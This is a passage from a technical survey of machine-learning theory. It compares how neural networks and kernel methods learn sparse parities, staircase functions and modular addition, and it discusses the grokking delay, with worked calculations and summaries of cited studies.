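*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) makes the relevant bits easy to find by changing the input distribution. Half of the strings are drawn uniformly at random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are uniform. For odd k, each relevant bit equals the label on this second half, so its overall correlation with the label is ½. The irrelevant bits have no correlation with the label.

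The network has two layers and trains by gradient descent on the exact average loss over the distribution, so the theorem gives counts of steps and neurons but not of examples. After one step, enough neurons respond to the sum of the relevant bits and hardly at all to the other bits. The parity depends only on this sum, so the output layer can build it from neurons with different slopes. For example, x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which takes two ReLU neurons and a constant.

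On the same distributions, Daniely and Malach show that a linear model on N fixed features with values between −1 and 1 fails on at least one parity unless N times the squared norm of its weights is of order 4^k. The number of neurons and training steps the network needs is only polynomial in k. But their bound on the network's error is small only when d is far above k^34, so it is useful only for extremely long strings.

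Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, kept the strings uniform, so that no single bit correlates with the label. Consider one ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1, trained to increase the average of label times output. The gradient for weight i is the average of

χ_S(x) · xᵢ · 1[x₁ + … + x_d > 0],

where S is the set of relevant bits and the last factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If i is in S, multiplying by xᵢ removes that bit from the parity and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If i is not in S, it leaves a product of k + 1 bits. Each gradient entry is therefore a Fourier coefficient of the neuron's on-off pattern, of degree k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for the others. The on-off pattern is the majority function up to a shift and a factor, and its coefficients at odd degree j shrink like d^(−j/2).

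With 41 bits and k = 4, the gradient has magnitude 0.0016 for each of the four relevant bits and 0.00013 for each of the other 37. Averaging over B examples leaves a random error of about 0.7/√B, which equals 0.0016 at B = 200,000, so picking out the four bits reliably from a single step takes a few million examples. In general, the number of examples needed is of order d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors.

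A kernel needs order d^k examples, and the neuron saves one factor of d because each weight tests only the C(d − 1, k − 1) parities that contain its own bit. Because of the constants, though, this one-step method takes a few million examples at 41 bits, far more than the kernel's lower bound of about 100,000. It would need fewer examples than the kernel's bound only at roughly a thousand bits.

Barak and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about complete training for even k and odd d. A two-layer ReLU network with about 2^k·k neurons, up to logarithmic factors, learns any k-bit parity by SGD from random starting weights of ±1. Each batch needs on the order of d^k examples and the number of steps grows in proportion to d, so the total is of order d^(k+1) examples. The theorem does not show that the network needs fewer examples than a kernel. It does prove a saving in size, because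 any fixed set of D features with lengths at most 1, including the network's own NTK features, fails on some k-bit parity unless D times the squared norm of the output weights is of order C(d, k).

### Progress that the loss does not show

In Barak and colleagues' experiments, training also succeeded in many cases that the theorem does not cover. They tried strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, parities of two to four bits, batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights and 15 network designs, from wide ReLU networks to a single neuron with a sine activation. For every combination, some learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small transformers also succeeded, but needed batches of at least 16.

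In most runs, the error stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then fell abruptly. That looks like a random search that eventually hits on the right bits, and Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this reading:

- In a million runs on one problem, none finished much earlier than the typical run, whereas a random search is sometimes lucky at once.
- Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples.
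- Wider networks did not finish faster in proportion to their width, as a search with more guesses per step would.

During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start kept growing, and it grew differently when the labels were pure noise.

An idealised network shows why slow growth in the weights produces a sudden drop in the error. Its input string has k equal blocks with one relevant bit in each, and its output is the product of k linear functions, one per block. If all weights start at 1 and the network trains to increase the average of label times output, only the k relevant weights change. They stay equal, and their common value u grows at the rate u^(k−1). For k = 4, the time left before u becomes infinite is 1/(2u²), which is ½ at the start. With blocks of 25 bits, the relevant weight in each block matches the combined effect of the other 24 when u = √24, which leaves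 a time of 1/48. By then 96% of the training time has passed, but the accuracy is only just over 61%. Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, the share of time spent near chance level tends to one as the blocks get longer.

When they trained on a fixed set of far fewer than d^k examples, with weight decay, the networks often fitted the training labels first and learned the parity much later. This is grokking. Reusing examples also makes the comparison with kernels much more favourable to networks at small d. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on fixed training sets, using Adam (a standard variant of gradient descent), and compared them with regression on a four-layer NTK. The table adds the counting bound for each case:

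| Bits d | Parity size k | Examples | Lowest possible kernel error | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

In the second row there are more examples than three-bit parities, so the counting bound allows an error of zero, but the NTK was still close to useless. The network's errors are from the best of three starting points, which makes them somewhat too low, but the gap between the network and the NTK is too large for that to matter.

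### Parities of many bits

Gradient training also fails when k is large, for almost the same reason as a kernel. The labels affect each gradient entry only through an average of the form E[y·g(x)], where g is the derivative of the output with respect to one weight. If g has mean square one, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most one. For a typical parity of 20 bits out of 40, the correlation is therefore at most 1/√C(40, 20), or about 0.000003. Sampling noise hides a correlation of this size unless the average includes about 140 billion examples. A step that follows noise moves the weights in the same way whatever the true parity is, so the updated weights carry no information about the parity that could help later steps.

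This argument extends to any method that learns only from noisy averages of this kind, which theorists call statistical queries. Barak and colleagues cite the classical result that such methods need on the order of d^k queries to learn k-bit parities, so SGD is close to the limit for such methods. Gaussian elimination, which is not limited to averages, can do much better. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, each noiseless example is a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, and elimination recovers a parity of any size from slightly more than d examples. Elimination fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, and theorists believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as d to a power proportional to k.

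### Staircases

The parity x₁x₂x₃ and the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ both have degree three and depend on the same three bits. A kernel needs order d³ examples to learn either one in full.

For a network trained by gradient descent, the extra terms make the last one much easier. In very long strings, each starting weight is tiny, so treat the weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ as starting at zero. Take a neuron with activation function e^z and output weight 1, and ignore the rest of the network, whose output is small early in training. Weight wᵢ then grows at the rate E[f(x) xᵢ e^(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)], where f is the target. For the sum, the leading terms for small weights are

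dw₁/dt = 1, dw₂/dt = w₁, dw₃/dt = w₁w₂,

which give w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8. The term x₁ moves the first weight. Once that weight is nonzero, x₁x₂ correlates with x₂ through the neuron, and once both are nonzero, x₁x₂x₃ reveals x₃. For the parity alone, the rates are w₂w₃, w₁w₃ and w₁w₂, and all three weights stay at zero.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this into a nearly exact condition. A function has the merged-staircase property if its characters with nonzero coefficients can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The sum above has it, and so does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, whose last term adds no new bit. The functions x₁x₂x₃, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ do not.

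Abbe and colleagues studied a two-layer network with the mean-field scaling from the previous section, trained by SGD on fresh examples. They proved that it can learn a function of a small, fixed number of bits from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function has the property. The proof generalises the calculation with three weights. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the weights on x₂ and x₃ both grow at a rate proportional to their sum, so they stay at zero in the limit of long strings.

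The converse holds for almost all choices of the coefficients, and the exceptions are functions with certain symmetries. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has the property, but swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ together leaves it unchanged. Every neuron then has equal weights on x₁ and x₂, and equal weights on x₃ and x₄. The network therefore gives the products x₁x₃, x₂x₃, x₁x₄ and x₂x₄ the same coefficient, but the true coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The best shared value is ½, which leaves a mean squared error of 1, compared with a mean square of 4 for the function itself. A small change to the coefficient of x₁ breaks the symmetry.

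The general converse has limited practical relevance. Its proof trains the hidden layer first and the output layer afterwards, and uses an activation function that equals (1 + z)^L near zero, where L = 2^(8P) and P is the number of relevant bits. For three bits, L is about 16.8 million. Abbe and colleagues extend the result to other smooth activation functions under a further condition. For the plain staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, the activation function need only be smooth enough and have nonzero derivatives at zero up to order P. In a simulation with 100 bits, 100 neurons and a staircase of four terms, the network learned the terms in order of degree, and its error closely followed the theory's curve for infinitely long strings.

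### Leap complexity

Functions outside the merged-staircase class are harder to learn, by different amounts. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difficulty by the leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits added in any one step when the function's characters are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A merged staircase has leap 1 and a parity of k bits has leap k. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its last term adds four new bits.

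They conjecture that SGD learns almost every function of a small, fixed number of bits in about d steps if the function's leap ℓ is 1 or 2, and in about d^(ℓ−1) steps if the leap is larger, up to logarithmic factors. Each step uses a new example, so the number of examples is the same.

| Target | Degree | Leap | Examples for a kernel | Examples for SGD (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 | d³ | d |
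| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 | d³ | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | d³ | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 3 | d⁶ | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ |

The last two rows differ by one added term, which cuts the examples needed by a factor of d³. The second row is consistent with the merged-staircase theorem, which rules out learning x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ from a fixed multiple of d examples, because the conjecture allows extra logarithmic factors.

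For strings of bits, the evidence for these rates is experiments and a matching lower bound for methods that learn only from correlations with the labels. The proof that SGD reaches the rates covers a class of targets on Gaussian inputs, and uses a smooth two-layer network trained one layer at a time with modified gradient steps. Its result that the error falls in stages requires each leap to be at least as large as the one before.

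In an experiment on 100 bits, a network of 300 neurons learned

x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄,

training both layers at once. The error fell in four stages with long plateaus between them. The first stage took roughly d steps, the next two about d³ each and the last about d⁴, as leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 predict. There are 4 × 10¹⁶ parities of 14 bits out of 100, and the counting bound says that a kernel needs a number of examples comparable to this to learn the last term.

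The conjecture covers only training where the network sees each example once. If it can reuse examples, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about d^(ℓ/2) are enough, or d if the leap is below 2. For a four-bit parity on 30 bits, this is about 900 examples instead of 27,000, which fits with Ganguli and Constantinescu's networks succeeding on 5,000.

### Biased bits

*Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* covers the case where the bits have random biases. A high leap is then no longer an obstacle, because the label correlates with each relevant bit. If the label is x₁x₂x₃ and bit i has mean μᵢ, the label's correlation with the first bit, centred and rescaled to variance one, is μ₂μ₃√(1 − μ₁²). When all three means are ½, this is about 0.22, however long the string is. The target therefore has leap 1 under the biased distribution, and a single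 gradient step on a batch of about d² examples is enough to identify its relevant bits.

The means in the theorem are random numbers between −η and η. For a function of k bits, the correlations shrink like η^(k−1), so the bias has to be substantial. If η tends to zero as d grows, the complexity of learning rises back towards d^(k−1). For any fixed set of means there are still hard targets, such as the product of k bits that have each had their mean subtracted. The theorem implies that such targets are rare, since a small change in the means makes them easy to learn. In experiments on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ with 512 neurons, the plateaus gradually disappeared as η rose from 0 to 0.5, and the training time grew more slowly with the length of the string.

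The bias helps fixed-feature models much less. If every bit has mean ½, the product of the three bits with their means subtracted accounts for a fraction (¾)³ = 0.42 of the mean square of x₁x₂x₃. The products for different triples are orthonormal after rescaling, so the counting argument applies to them. With 1,000 examples of 40 bits, a fixed-feature model's error, averaged over all triples, is at least 0.42 × 0.90 = 0.38. As in Daniely and Malach's theorem, the network's advantage here depends on the input distribution, unlike separations that hold under every distribution.

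### A claimed exponential gap for compositional targets

The targets so far become harder for kernels as the strings get longer. Ganguli and Constantinescu look for a gap between kernels and the best possible method that grows with the depth of the target while the input stays one-dimensional. Their example is a sawtooth, made by applying the same tent-shaped function L times to a point on a circle. The sawtooth has 2^(L−1) peaks, and 98.6% of its variance lies at frequency 2^(L−1). A network with L layers of two neurons each can represent it exactly. They claim that NTK regression needs order 4^L examples, while the best possible method needs a number polynomial in L.

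The proof of the 4^L factor does not hold. It starts from the sawtooth's kernel norm, the penalty that kernel regression assigns to it, whose square is of order 4^L. It then takes a lower bound on the worst error over all functions with at most that norm and applies it to the sawtooth, but such a bound need not hold for any particular function in the set. The bound is also wrong as stated. Its derivation compares two functions that noisy data cannot tell apart, which gives an error of order noise variance over n, with no factor of 4^L.

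Counting waves still gives an exponential bound, but a smaller one. The kernel's eigenvalues fall roughly as one over the square of the frequency. About 2^L waves have frequency up to 2^(L−1), and each is at least as learnable as the sawtooth's main wave. The main wave's learnability is therefore at most about n/2^L, and the kernel needs order 2^L examples. For L = 12, that is about 4,000 examples, compared with 17 million for 4^L. The same faulty step appears in the paper's proof that kernels need order d^k examples for parities, but there the counting bound gives the right rate without that step.

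The polynomial sample count for networks assumes a method that can search over all networks of the given size. Ganguli and Constantinescu could not get trained networks to learn the sawtooth for L ≥ 5. They tried several depths and widths, shortcut connections, two optimisers and even starting from the exact solution's construction, but every run ended at an error of 1/12, the same as always predicting the average. On smooth, low-frequency waves, NTK regression did as well as a trained network on small training sets and better on large ones.

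## Modular addition: why the kernel phase cannot generalise

A fixed-feature model needs too many examples to learn parities because the same features have to work for every possible choice of bits. Addition modulo a prime p is a single function, but it causes the same problem because, with the usual encoding of the inputs, a kernel treats the addition table no differently from a scrambled version of it.

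The inputs are pairs (a, b) of integers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 5, the pair (3, 4) has the answer 2. The full table of pairs and answers has p² entries, or 12,769 for p = 113. A learner trains on a random part of the table and predicts the rest. Networks usually receive each number as a one-hot vector, so the input has 2p coordinates, two of which are 1 and the rest 0. This encoding does not indicate that 4 comes after 3. The network outputs a score for each of the p possible answers and predicts the one with the highest score.

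In 2022, Power and co-authors trained small transformers on tables like this one. The networks fitted the training pairs early but got the held-out pairs right only much later. This delay, called grokking, also occurs with parities of a few bits and, under some settings, with images. A popular explanation splits training into a kernel phase, which fits the training pairs, and a later feature-learning phase, which generalises. For modular addition, the kernel phase's failure to generalise can be calculated.

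### A kernel that only counts matches

With one-hot inputs, as Lippl and Stachenfeld found, the averaged kernel only counts how many positions of two inputs match. In a two-layer network, a hidden neuron computes σ(q_a + r_b), where q_a and r_b are its weights for the two numbers. For the activation function σ(z) = z² and Gaussian weights of variance one, the conjugate kernel is 4 if neither number matches, 6 if one does and 12 if both do. In other words,

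K = 4 + 2·[a = a′] + 2·[b = b′] + 4·[a = a′ and b = b′],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The NTK has the same form with different constants, because its extra term multiplies a function of the matches by the inner product of the inputs, which is the number of matches.

The eigenfunctions of such a kernel fall into three groups: the constant, the functions of a alone or b alone that average zero, and the "interaction tables", which average zero over every row and every column. The interaction tables form a space of (p − 1)² dimensions and all have the same eigenvalue. The table gives the numbers for p = 113. Its learnabilities are estimates from the formula for the ring, assuming the learner sees 30% of the pairs (3,831) and the ridge is zero.

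| Functions | Dimensions | Eigenvalue | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 4.04 | 1.00 |
| Functions of a alone or b alone | 224 | 0.0180 | 0.96 |
| Interaction tables | 12,544 | 0.000313 | 0.29 |

For each possible answer c, the target is a table with a 1 wherever a + b leaves remainder c when divided by p and a 0 elsewhere. Each row and column contains exactly one 1, so subtracting the mean, 1/p, leaves a table whose rows and columns all average zero. Apart from its mean, the target is therefore purely an interaction between a and b. In Fourier terms, the target is a sum of waves in a + b, such as cos(2π·3(a + b)/p). The kernel gives these waves the same eigenvalue as waves such as cos(2π(3a + 40b)/p), which are not functions of a + b.

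The counting bound for parities also applies here, with the numbers relabelled instead of the bits reordered. Schur's lemma, a standard result on symmetry, implies that every interaction table has the same learnability, so that learnability is at most n/(p − 1)². For n = 3,831 pairs, this bound is 0.305, so the mean squared error is at least (1 − 0.305)² = 0.48 times the error of always guessing the constant 1/p. The geometric argument used for parities raises this factor to 1 − 0.305 = 0.69.

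This average understates the kernel's error on unseen pairs, because it includes the 30% of the table on which the kernel reproduces the labels exactly. On the unseen pairs alone, the error is at least 0.69/0.70, or 99%, of the constant guess's error, and the formula estimates it at 107%. The kernel has therefore learned nothing about the pairs outside its training set.

### The right answer comes last

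For a held-out pair (a, b), the last term of K is zero for every training example, because no training example matches both numbers. The score for each possible answer is then a constant plus a term that depends only on a and a term that depends only on b.

These additive scores are biased against the correct answer. Each answer occurs once in every row and column of the addition table, so if the pair (a, b) is missing from the training set, its answer is missing from the training labels in row a and column b. The answers that do occur there get higher scores.

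Suppose the learner has seen every pair in the table for p = 113 except one. The kernel above gives the correct answer for that pair a score of −0.0086 and each of the 112 wrong answers a score of 0.0090. The correct answer scores lowest whichever pair is missing, and for any kernel of this form that gives positive weight to single matches. This explains why test accuracy before grokking is often close to zero, below the 1/p expected from random guessing.

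### The bound for networks in the kernel regime

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved the lower bound for a wider class of kernels, including those of finite networks whose outputs share hidden neurons. They used a two-layer network with squared activations and no biases, in two versions of the task:

- In classification, the input is a pair (a, b) and the network gives p scores. There are p² examples.
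- In regression, the input is a triple (a, b, c) and the network has to output p if a + b leaves remainder c, and 0 otherwise. There are p³ examples, and one pair carries as much information as p triples.

For kernel methods that are equivariant under relabelling, they proved that the expected squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero, as long as the training set is smaller than some constant fraction of all the examples. Their explicit bound for classification, as a share of the zero prediction's error, is

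1 − 1/p − (n/p²)·e^(2/(p−1)).

For p = 113, it stays above one half until the learner has seen 48% of the pairs. The result extends to sums of m numbers, where a kernel needs to see a constant fraction of all p^m inputs.

The kernel fails because it is equivariant and its features are fixed. It has to learn every relabelled addition table equally well with the features it had at the start, and together these tables span the whole space of interaction tables. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that training the whole network from independent starting weights is also equivariant, with either gradient descent or Adam. The network therefore also has to learn every relabelled table equally well, but it can, because it develops different features for each one.

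Grokking begins with a network that fits the training pairs but fails on unseen ones, so Mohamadi and colleagues also asked when the kernel can fit the training pairs. In the regression version, the network has 3p weights per hidden neuron. With fewer than n/(3p) neurons, it has fewer gradient features than the n training examples, so the kernel cannot fit some sets of labels. They proved that a width of order n/p, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to fit any consistent labels. A moderately wide network can therefore reach zero training error without leaving the kernel regime.

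As with parities, a bound on squared error does not determine how often the model chooses the right answer. For example, suppose the score for answer c is c(2(a + b) − c). For each c, this is a constant plus a term for a and a term for b. The highest score goes to the c closest to a + b in ordinary arithmetic, so the answer is right for every pair with a + b < p, just over half of the table. Multiplying these scores by a tiny positive number and adding 1/p gives almost the same squared error as the constant guess. Nothing about equivariance favours this ordering of the numbers, and in the calculation with one missing pair, one kind of kernel gets every held-out answer wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that there is a lower bound on classification error for all equivariant kernels, but proving one is still an open problem.

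### Fewer examples with small weights

Networks outside the kernel regime can do better if they fit the training data with small weights. Mohamadi and colleagues measure the size of a network by its largest weight, because recent theory links Adam, the optimiser used in most grokking experiments, to solutions where this weight is small.

In the regression version, Mohamadi and colleagues consider networks with at least 8p hidden neurons that fit all the training triples and whose largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The test error of any such network, divided by that of the zero prediction, is at most of order (p²/n)·log³ n. About p² of the p³ triples are therefore enough to generalise, up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on the existence of a good network with small weights, which they construct from Fourier waves, much like the solutions that trained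 networks reach.

For classification, the condition is on the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one. If the margin is of order p when the weights are scaled so that the largest is 1, the error rate after training on n pairs is at most of order √(p^(5/3)/n), up to logarithmic factors. About p^(5/3) of the p² pairs are then enough for a low error rate.

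These rates apply to large p. With its unknown constant set to one, the regression bound falls below the error of the zero prediction only when p exceeds about 30,000, even if the network is trained on the whole table. The classification rate is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the pairs, which is still 21% at p = 113. At the sizes used in practice, the evidence for the separation comes from experiments.

The theorems also assume that training ends at a small-weight solution, which Mohamadi and colleagues tested but did not prove. They trained networks of width 4p by gradient descent with a very small penalty on the largest weight. As the theory requires, the largest weight did not grow with p, and the networks generalised once they were trained on more than about p² triples. Without the penalty, a few weights did grow with p.

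### Measuring the kernel during training

If the two-phase account is right, the NTK should stay nearly constant until the network has fitted its training data. Mohamadi and colleagues approximated the NTK at intervals during training and measured its distance from the starting kernel. In both versions of the task, the kernel changed very little before the network fitted the data, and by orders of magnitude more afterwards. A one-layer transformer trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs behaved the same way.

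They also shrank the starting weights, which makes a network leave the kernel regime early. In the regression version with p = 47, this narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and eventually closed it. The training set contained about 11% of all triples. At that size, the bound implies that an equivariant kernel's error is at least 86% of the error from always predicting zero.

Training and test accuracy both rose more slowly, and the networks took longer to reach full test accuracy. The gap closed largely because the networks no longer memorised the training data quickly.

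### Kernels with the answer built in

The lower bound applies only to kernels that are unchanged when the inputs are relabelled. One kernel without this property is K = 1 if a + b and a′ + b′ have the same remainder modulo p, and K = 0 otherwise. It gives a held-out pair the answer of any training pair with the same remainder, so it fills in the whole table once the training set includes every remainder. With random pairs, this takes p(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p) of them on average, roughly p ln p. For p = 113 that is about 600 pairs, under 5% of the table.

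Hardly any learner can do better. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) derives a lower bound for any learner that treats the p answers alike, based on the remainders that never occur in training. When the right answer is one of those remainders, such a learner cannot tell which one it is.

This kernel succeeds because its designer chose it to suit modular addition. Its only eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues are functions of a + b. If the target is a + 2b, the kernel does no better than a constant guess, even when trained on the whole table. The conservation law allows a kernel to learn modular addition from a few hundred pairs only if it can learn almost no other functions.

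A fixed kernel can also learn modular addition from a weaker hint. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) multiplied the one-hot inputs by a fixed matrix before applying a standard Gaussian kernel. The matrix consisted of random circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The resulting kernel depends on differences such as a − b′ as well as on matches. It contains the cyclic order of the numbers but no formula for their sum. For p = 61, it learned addition without any change to its features. For multiplication, they first listed the nonzero numbers as successive powers of one number, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents.

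The same matrix also helped neural networks. A two-layer network trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs when the matrix was applied to its inputs, but had not done so after 3,000 epochs with plain one-hot inputs.

### Kernel machines that change their features

Mallinar and colleagues then asked whether a kernel machine could find the circulant matrix for itself. They used recursive feature machines, which alternate between fitting a kernel and updating the features. One round works as follows:

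1. Fit the training labels exactly by kernel regression with zero ridge. The kernel compares inputs through a matrix M, for example K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)².
2. At each training input, compute the gradient of the fitted function with respect to the input, form its outer product with itself, and average over the training set. The resulting 2p-by-2p matrix is large in the directions that affect the output most.
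3. Take the square root of this matrix as the new M.

In the first round, M is the identity, so the kernel only counts matches and the lower bound applies. In later rounds, M depends on the labels, so the model's features are no longer fixed.

For p = 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed about constant for the first eight or so rounds. Accuracy then jumped to 100% within a few more. The training loss was exactly zero in every round, so neither loss showed that the jump was coming. But the matrix M was changing. Mallinar and colleagues measured how much the entries of its off-diagonal blocks varied along the diagonals, a quantity that is zero for a circulant block. This variation fell almost linearly while test accuracy and test loss were flat.

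With p = 97, test accuracy after 30 rounds rose sharply when the training set reached about 25% of the pairs. Test loss fell gradually as the training set grew, so this threshold depends partly on using accuracy as the measure.

Trained networks learned the same kind of features. Mallinar and colleagues trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs for p = 61 and compared the products of the networks' first-layer weights with the averaged gradient matrix. The correlation was above 0.92 for all four arithmetic operations. Both matrices had circulant blocks, after reordering the numbers in the case of multiplication and division.

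Recursive feature machines confirm that a learner starting from matches has to change its features, as the lower bound implies. They also undermine the common assumption that the delay in grokking requires gradient descent, weight decay and competition between circuits inside a network, since a recursive feature machine has none of these. It also has no initial phase in which its features stay fixed.

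### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give the most direct experimental case for the two-phase account. They predict grokking when the initial NTK matches the target poorly, the training set is large enough for the network to generalise but too small for its initial kernel to do so, and training begins in the kernel regime. For modular addition on one-hot inputs, the match is nearly as poor as possible, since the whole centred target lies in the eigenspace of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.

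They worked out the details for D-dimensional Gaussian inputs and the target ½(β·x)², which depends on the input only through its component along β. The network averages N neurons with the activation function h + (ε/2)h² and multiplies the result by α. Its kernel at initialization has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. Learning the target with this kernel therefore takes on the order of D²/ε examples, while a network that aligns its neurons with β needs far fewer. When the number of examples was between these two amounts, the network first fitted the training data largely with linear functions, which don't help predict the target, so the test loss rose, and the neurons aligned with β only later.

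Chizat and colleagues had shown that a large α keeps a network close to its starting kernel. Kumar and colleagues varied α while keeping the network's design and data fixed, and divided the learning rate by α² so that the output moved at the same initial speed in every run. The delay grew with α and disappeared when α was small. Kumar and colleagues got the same result on handwritten digits and on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

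Another test left α unchanged and replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial NTK matrix on the training inputs. With the top eigenvector as the target, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised from that amount of data.

Some earlier explanations attributed grokking to a fall in the overall size of the weights. As a counterexample, Kumar and colleagues found that a two-layer network of 100 neurons, trained on 90% of the pairs for p = 23 by plain gradient descent without weight decay, grokked while its weights grew. The training set matters here, because Mallinar and colleagues found that networks trained by plain gradient steps on 40% of the pairs for p = 61 did not reach full test accuracy without weight decay or a similar penalty on the gradients. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*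 (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), by Lyu and co-authors, proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large starting weights and small weight decay. Early training approaches the kernel solution, and weight decay later moves the network to a solution with a large margin relative to the size of its weights. If the starting scale is α and the decay rate is λ, the switch comes after a time of order (ln α)/λ, because decay shrinks the weights like e^(−λt) and must reduce them by a factor of α. Halving the decay rate or squaring the starting scale therefore doubles the delay.

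*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a similar pair of phases in a more general setting, a fast approach to the kernel solution followed by a slow drift among solutions that all fit the data. It notes that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking is a symptom of badly scaled initialisation, which can be fixed by shrinking the weights or the output, or by enlarging the targets.

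### A delay with fixed features

A long delay can also occur when no feature changes. One example is the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose output should have the same sign as x₁. In the training data, x₁ is ±1 and x₂ is always 0. In the test data, both are ±1 at random. Gradient descent on squared error with a small weight decay λ brings w₁ close to 1 within a few units of time, which fits the training data. The training inputs give no gradient for w₂, so it shrinks only through weight decay, as s·e^(−λt) from a starting value s.

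As long as w₂ is larger than w₁, the output has the sign of x₂, and test accuracy is 50%. When w₂ falls below w₁, test accuracy jumps to 100%. The jump comes at t = (ln s)/λ, which is about 2,300 for s = 10 and λ = 0.001. This time has the same form as in Lyu and co-authors' theorem, although this model never leaves the kernel regime.

The same can happen in any fixed-feature model that has more weights than examples and starts from large weights, because training on the data leaves the weights unchanged in some directions. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai, 2024) studies a solvable linear case. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Kim on late generalisation with fixed features.

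A delay between fitting and generalising is therefore not evidence that a network has switched from fixed to changing features. But weight decay in a fixed-feature model can only remove what the starting weights added. It leaves the kernel solution, which is wrong on the held-out pairs in one-hot modular addition. A network that gets those pairs right must have changed its features at some point, whatever caused the delay.

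### When the features start to change

Mallinar and colleagues argue that a switch from fixed to changing features cannot be the general explanation of grokking, because their kernel machines improve their features from the first round. They are right about the general claim. The delay in those machines requires only that the features improve gradually and that the prediction flips once they have improved enough, as in Barak and colleagues' idealised network for parities.

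Mallinar and colleagues also doubt that the switch out of the kernel regime happens in ordinary networks. In their networks for p = 61, the similarity between the current and final feature matrices rose almost linearly from early in training for all four operations, although for addition and subtraction the circulant structure appeared only after a delay. This seems to conflict with the nearly constant NTK that Mohamadi and colleagues measured, but the two teams trained differently. Mallinar and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and batches of 32, which push a network out of the kernel regime quickly. Mohamadi and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent with a penalty of 10⁻²⁰ in their classification runs. The two teams also used different measures, and a small change in the kernel can already point in the direction of the final features.

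The experiments with α are the best evidence for the two-phase account in networks, because they vary how soon features change and measure the effect on the delay. They show that starting in the kernel regime lengthens the delay, but not that every network that groks started there. Kumar and colleagues also leave open how long the delay should be for a given training set and how adaptive optimisers such as Adam affect it.

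Even after the features have become useful, the network may take a while to use them. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 two-layer ReLU networks on 768 of the 961 pairs for p = 31, with large initial weights in the first layer. Over a preselected window of 7,500 updates, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. Meanwhile, the share of the hidden layer's variance that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to about 12%.

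At intervals, they also fitted a new output layer to the network's current hidden features, using ridge regression on the training pairs, and tested it on the held-out pairs. In every run, the new output layer had reached 90% accuracy by update 6,500, while the network's own output layer took between 9,631 and 11,665 updates.

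## Which Fourier features trained networks learn on modular addition and other groups

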